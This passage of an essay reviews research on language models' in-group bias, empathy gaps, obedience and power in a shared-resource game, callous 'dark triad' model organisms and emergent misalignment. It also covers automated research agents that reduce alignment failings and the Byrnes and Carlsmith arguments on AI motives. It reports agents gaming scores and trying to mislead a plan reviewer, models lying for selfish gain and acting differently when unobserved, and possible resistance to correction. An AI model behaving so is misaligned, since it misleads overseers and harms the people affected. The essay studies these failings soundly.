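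Similar gaps exist in Chinese models. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports that instruction tuning often narrowed the difference in sentiment, but differences in toxicity tended to persist.

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested for something closer to a failure of empathy than a tendency to complain about "them". The researchers told a model to play a person of a particular race, nationality or religion, gave it another person's account of an emotional event, such as feeling sad after a job rejection, and asked how strongly that person had felt the emotion. They used 6,050 accounts and varied only the identities. In the basic version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rated feelings as stronger by 1.7 to 2.4 standard deviations when they belonged to someone in its character's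 own group. In a version of the model with almost nine times as many parameters, the gap was 0.66 standard deviations for race, 0.33 for nationality and slightly negative for religion.

These are standard deviations of the average ratings for different pairs of identities, so even a large gap might amount to only a few points on the 0 to 100 scale. It is also unclear whether the test measures the model's own bias or the bias it attributes to people. A novelist can write a convincing bigot without being one, and a model playing a white American may only be predicting, correctly, that people feel less for outsiders.

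### Copying the group

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) gave models a task much like the one Henri Tajfel gave schoolboys. Eight agents, in two groups with arbitrary names, spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen ran this with 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

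With GPT-4.1 mini, a group label alone led agents to give insiders 6.2 more points out of 10 than outsiders when they couldn't keep any points themselves. When they had the option of keeping points, the gap was 1.8. Earlier experiments on models had not offered this option, so they probably exaggerated how much a bare label matters.

The groups' actions in earlier rounds mattered more. To study this, Chen replaced the real records of those rounds with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to insiders than to outsiders.

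| Model | Record: each group favours itself | Record: everyone splits evenly | Record: agent's own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

GPT-6 Astra would have passed an ordinary test for group bias, since it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds. But its agents had all started out fair, so there was no favouritism to copy. When the record did contain favouritism, Astra copied it, mainly from the other agents. A record of only its own past favouritism produced a gap of 0.2, while a record of only the others' favouritism produced a gap of 5.0.

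Tajfel's boys favoured their own group without seeing anyone else do it. Most of these models behaved more like the policemen at Józefów, who took their standards from their comrades. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, because models seem to act fairly when the agents around them do. But testing a model among fair partners won't show how it behaves among unfair ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, because it copied generosity to the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own. Something in its training seems to have made it reluctant to favour its own group, though we can't tell from the experiment what it was.

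The size of these effects depended on how the instructions were worded, and plainer wording removed the effect of past rounds in some smaller models. Chen therefore makes the strong form of the claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models. How an agent classifies the other side may also matter. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that agents favoured their own group over other AI agents, but not over a group the experimenters described as human.

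### Kings and a shared pool

Researchers have tested obedience and power in models too, though less thoroughly. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking by AI agents, describes a 2023 experiment in which versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 played participants in Stanley Milgram's study and kept raising the shocks when an authority told them to. This is weak evidence about obedience, because the models' training text almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's study, and the models may have been reproducing those accounts.

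Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent power over a resource that it shared with three others. The four agents were copies of the same model, so selection can't explain any difference between ruler and ruled. The pool began at $120. After each round whatever remained doubled, up to $120 again, so the group could take half every time without running it down. Each agent earned

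payoff in a round = amount taken ÷ 3 + amount left in the pool ÷ 4

An agent that took another $3 therefore gained 25 cents in that round and cost each of the other three 75 cents. Borah's main results cover six models, with five runs of each version.

| Version | Power of the fourth agent | Runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | None | 27 of 30 |
| Boss | Moves last, knowing what the others took | 14 of 30 |
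| King | Moves last and can take everything left | 7 of 30 |
| King who controls information | Can also misreport the size of the pool | 4 of 30 |

A boss could take no more than anyone else, so a bigger prize doesn't explain why the pool failed more often when there was a boss. Perhaps the boss treated whatever the workers had left as spare. For kings, a bigger prize is an obvious explanation. As in the Swiss leadership experiments, it doesn't require any change in how much the ruler cares.

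Many of the kings also acted against their own interests. If everyone takes $15 a round, the pool stays full and each agent earns $240 over the game. A king who takes all of the remaining $75 in the first round earns $25 and ends the game. Yet kings running on GPT-4o mini took 96 per cent of what was left, and their pools lasted about one round.

Even the more successful kings may not have cared about the others. GPT-4o and o3 were the only models whose pools ever lasted 12 rounds under a king with no control over information. In the runs that Borah plots, their kings took very little until the final round and then took a large share. A patient but selfish ruler would do the same, because after the final round he has nothing left to gain from holding back. A ruler who cared about the others would have had no more reason to empty the pool in round 12 than in round 1. All six models are now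 old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, so their pools might last longer even if their kings cared no more about the others than these did.

Accountability may help models as it helps people. *PAVE* describes a 2026 experiment with a similar shared resource in which GPT-4 agents voted on policies and elected a leader. Groups with elected leaders did better than groups without leaders, and their resources lasted longer.

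### Callousness from a questionnaire

In March 2026, Lulla, Collins and colleagues described in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* how they had deliberately made language models callous so that others could study them. They started with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained them on standard personality questionnaires for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Each statement was paired with the answer an extreme scorer would give, and the smallest set had only 36 statements. They also made kinder versions by reversing the answers, which brought the total to 56 altered models.

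The researchers then tested the models on different questionnaires, moral dilemmas, and situations where lying would benefit the model and harm someone else.

| Average result | Unaltered models | After training on psychopathic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Not enjoying others' pain (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 |
| Approval of harm that had no good justification | 22% | 50% |
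| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.53 |

This only loosely resembles the usual picture of a psychopath, who can work out what people feel but doesn't mind their pain. Models trained on the psychopathy questionnaire scored even higher on Machiavellianism (3.96) than on psychopathy, so the training seems to have produced a generally nasty character. The altered models also became poor at following instructions, because they had learned to give very short answers. Even the unaltered models, when they had the chance to tell a selfish lie, did so about a third of the time.

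Training can have this effect even when it never mentions personality. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it depended less on the harm in the code than on what writing it implied about the writer.

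A language model has learned to predict the writing of many sorts of people, so a little training may be enough to change which sort it resembles, whereas filling in 36 answers would not make a person a psychopath. Lulla and colleagues suspect that safety training suppresses the callous characters but leaves them available. They point out that psychopathy, the trait on which unaltered models scored lowest, rose the most. This is weak evidence, because the lowest score had the most room to rise.

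### Training the failings out

If a small amount of training can make a model worse, it might also improve one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failings in small open models, including deception, social bias and power-seeking. Each agent, built with Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. For all ten failings, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents never had access to. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

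The agents had to improve scores on several tests of each failing at once. When they worked on a single test, the improvement didn't generalise, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failings, close to the 72 per cent scored by the model Anthropic released. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues did not check whether such gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their method also works only on failings that someone already knows how to measure.

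Models can act differently when the context suggests they are unobserved, so a good score under observation may overstate the improvement. A monitor also caught the research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans.

Removing a failing from a trained model looks harder than training against it. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) identified the internal connections that contributed most to the "us" and "them" bias in four older open models. Interfering with those connections reduced the bias more than interfering with random ones, but it also substantially damaged the models' grammar, common sense and ability to predict ordinary text. Further training also changed which connections mattered most,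 so they would need to be identified again.

### What kind conduct in a model shows

Tom Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were kinder than most people, and some of the newest models divide points more fairly than the boys in Tajfel's experiments did. This doesn't settle whether the models care or whether their behavior will last.

Steven Byrnes attributes the models' behaviour to imitation of people, who have what he calls Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he says optimists find this hopeful, while pessimists call the behaviour fake, brittle or unstable and expect it to break down as models become more powerful. He says he doesn't know who is right, and he stays out of the argument because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

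His theory does suggest what imitation might miss. Approval Reward affects which desires people want to have, as well as how they behave. They want to be the kind of person their friends would admire, so they can accept that their values may change, and they feel uneasy about "helping" someone who objects to the help. An agent that simply wants some outcome has a reason to keep wanting it, because wanting it helps bring it about. A model that copied only the outward signs of Approval Reward might accept correction in conversation but resist it when it has a goal to protect.

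The experiments support the claim that models' kindness is brittle better than the prediction that it will break down. Thirty-six questionnaire answers or a record of other agents' favouritism were enough to change how models behaved, but someone had to supply the answers and invent the record. The evidence on whether kindness decays by itself as models grow is slight and mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were very slightly more hostile to "them", while Hou and colleagues found a smaller empathy gap in the larger model they tested.

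Carlsmith doubts that a safe AI needs humanlike motives. In an essay answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, he grants that the motives of today's models may be very strange underneath, and that strange motives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals with enormous power. But he thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to deceive people, escape or seize control. Such an AI need not share anyone's picture of a good future. Carlsmith compares it to image-recognition programs, which can make mistakes that no person would make. This suggests that they work differently from human vision, but they are still reliable enough to use.

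He gives two reasons for some optimism. The first is that a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers start training its conduct, whereas evolution could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because early humans had no concept of a gene. The second is that pessimists who treat each alarming incident as evidence should also count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

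Borah's kings illustrate the kind of restraint that Carlsmith has in mind. A king who refuses to take more than his share would still refuse in the last round, when a king who left the pool alone only because he would need it later has no reason to hold back. Carlsmith admits that an AI with such scruples might find a harmful plan that violates none of them, and that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and if this can't be avoided, he wants to move quickly to something safer. His proposal also doesn't depend on whether caring can be trained, since an AI could meet his standard without caring about anyone.

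Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues warned in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) about AI that recognizes people's feelings without sharing them. As Lulla and colleagues explain the concern, most work on artificial empathy tries to give machines cognitive empathy without affective empathy. A system that can tell when people are most vulnerable but shares none of their feelings is well equipped to manipulate them. Language models get better every year at telling when people are vulnerable.

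The warning doesn't mean that an AI must feel people's pain to care about them, since a surgeon can care about patients without feeling theirs. But it does suggest that questionnaires are a poor way to check whether a model cares. The unaltered models scored 4.64 out of 5 for not enjoying other people's pain, and a competent swindler would give the same answers. Kindness is harder to fake when it requires giving something up, which is an advantage of Yujiao Chen's version of the points game. But nobody knows whether a model that gives away points has lost anything it values.
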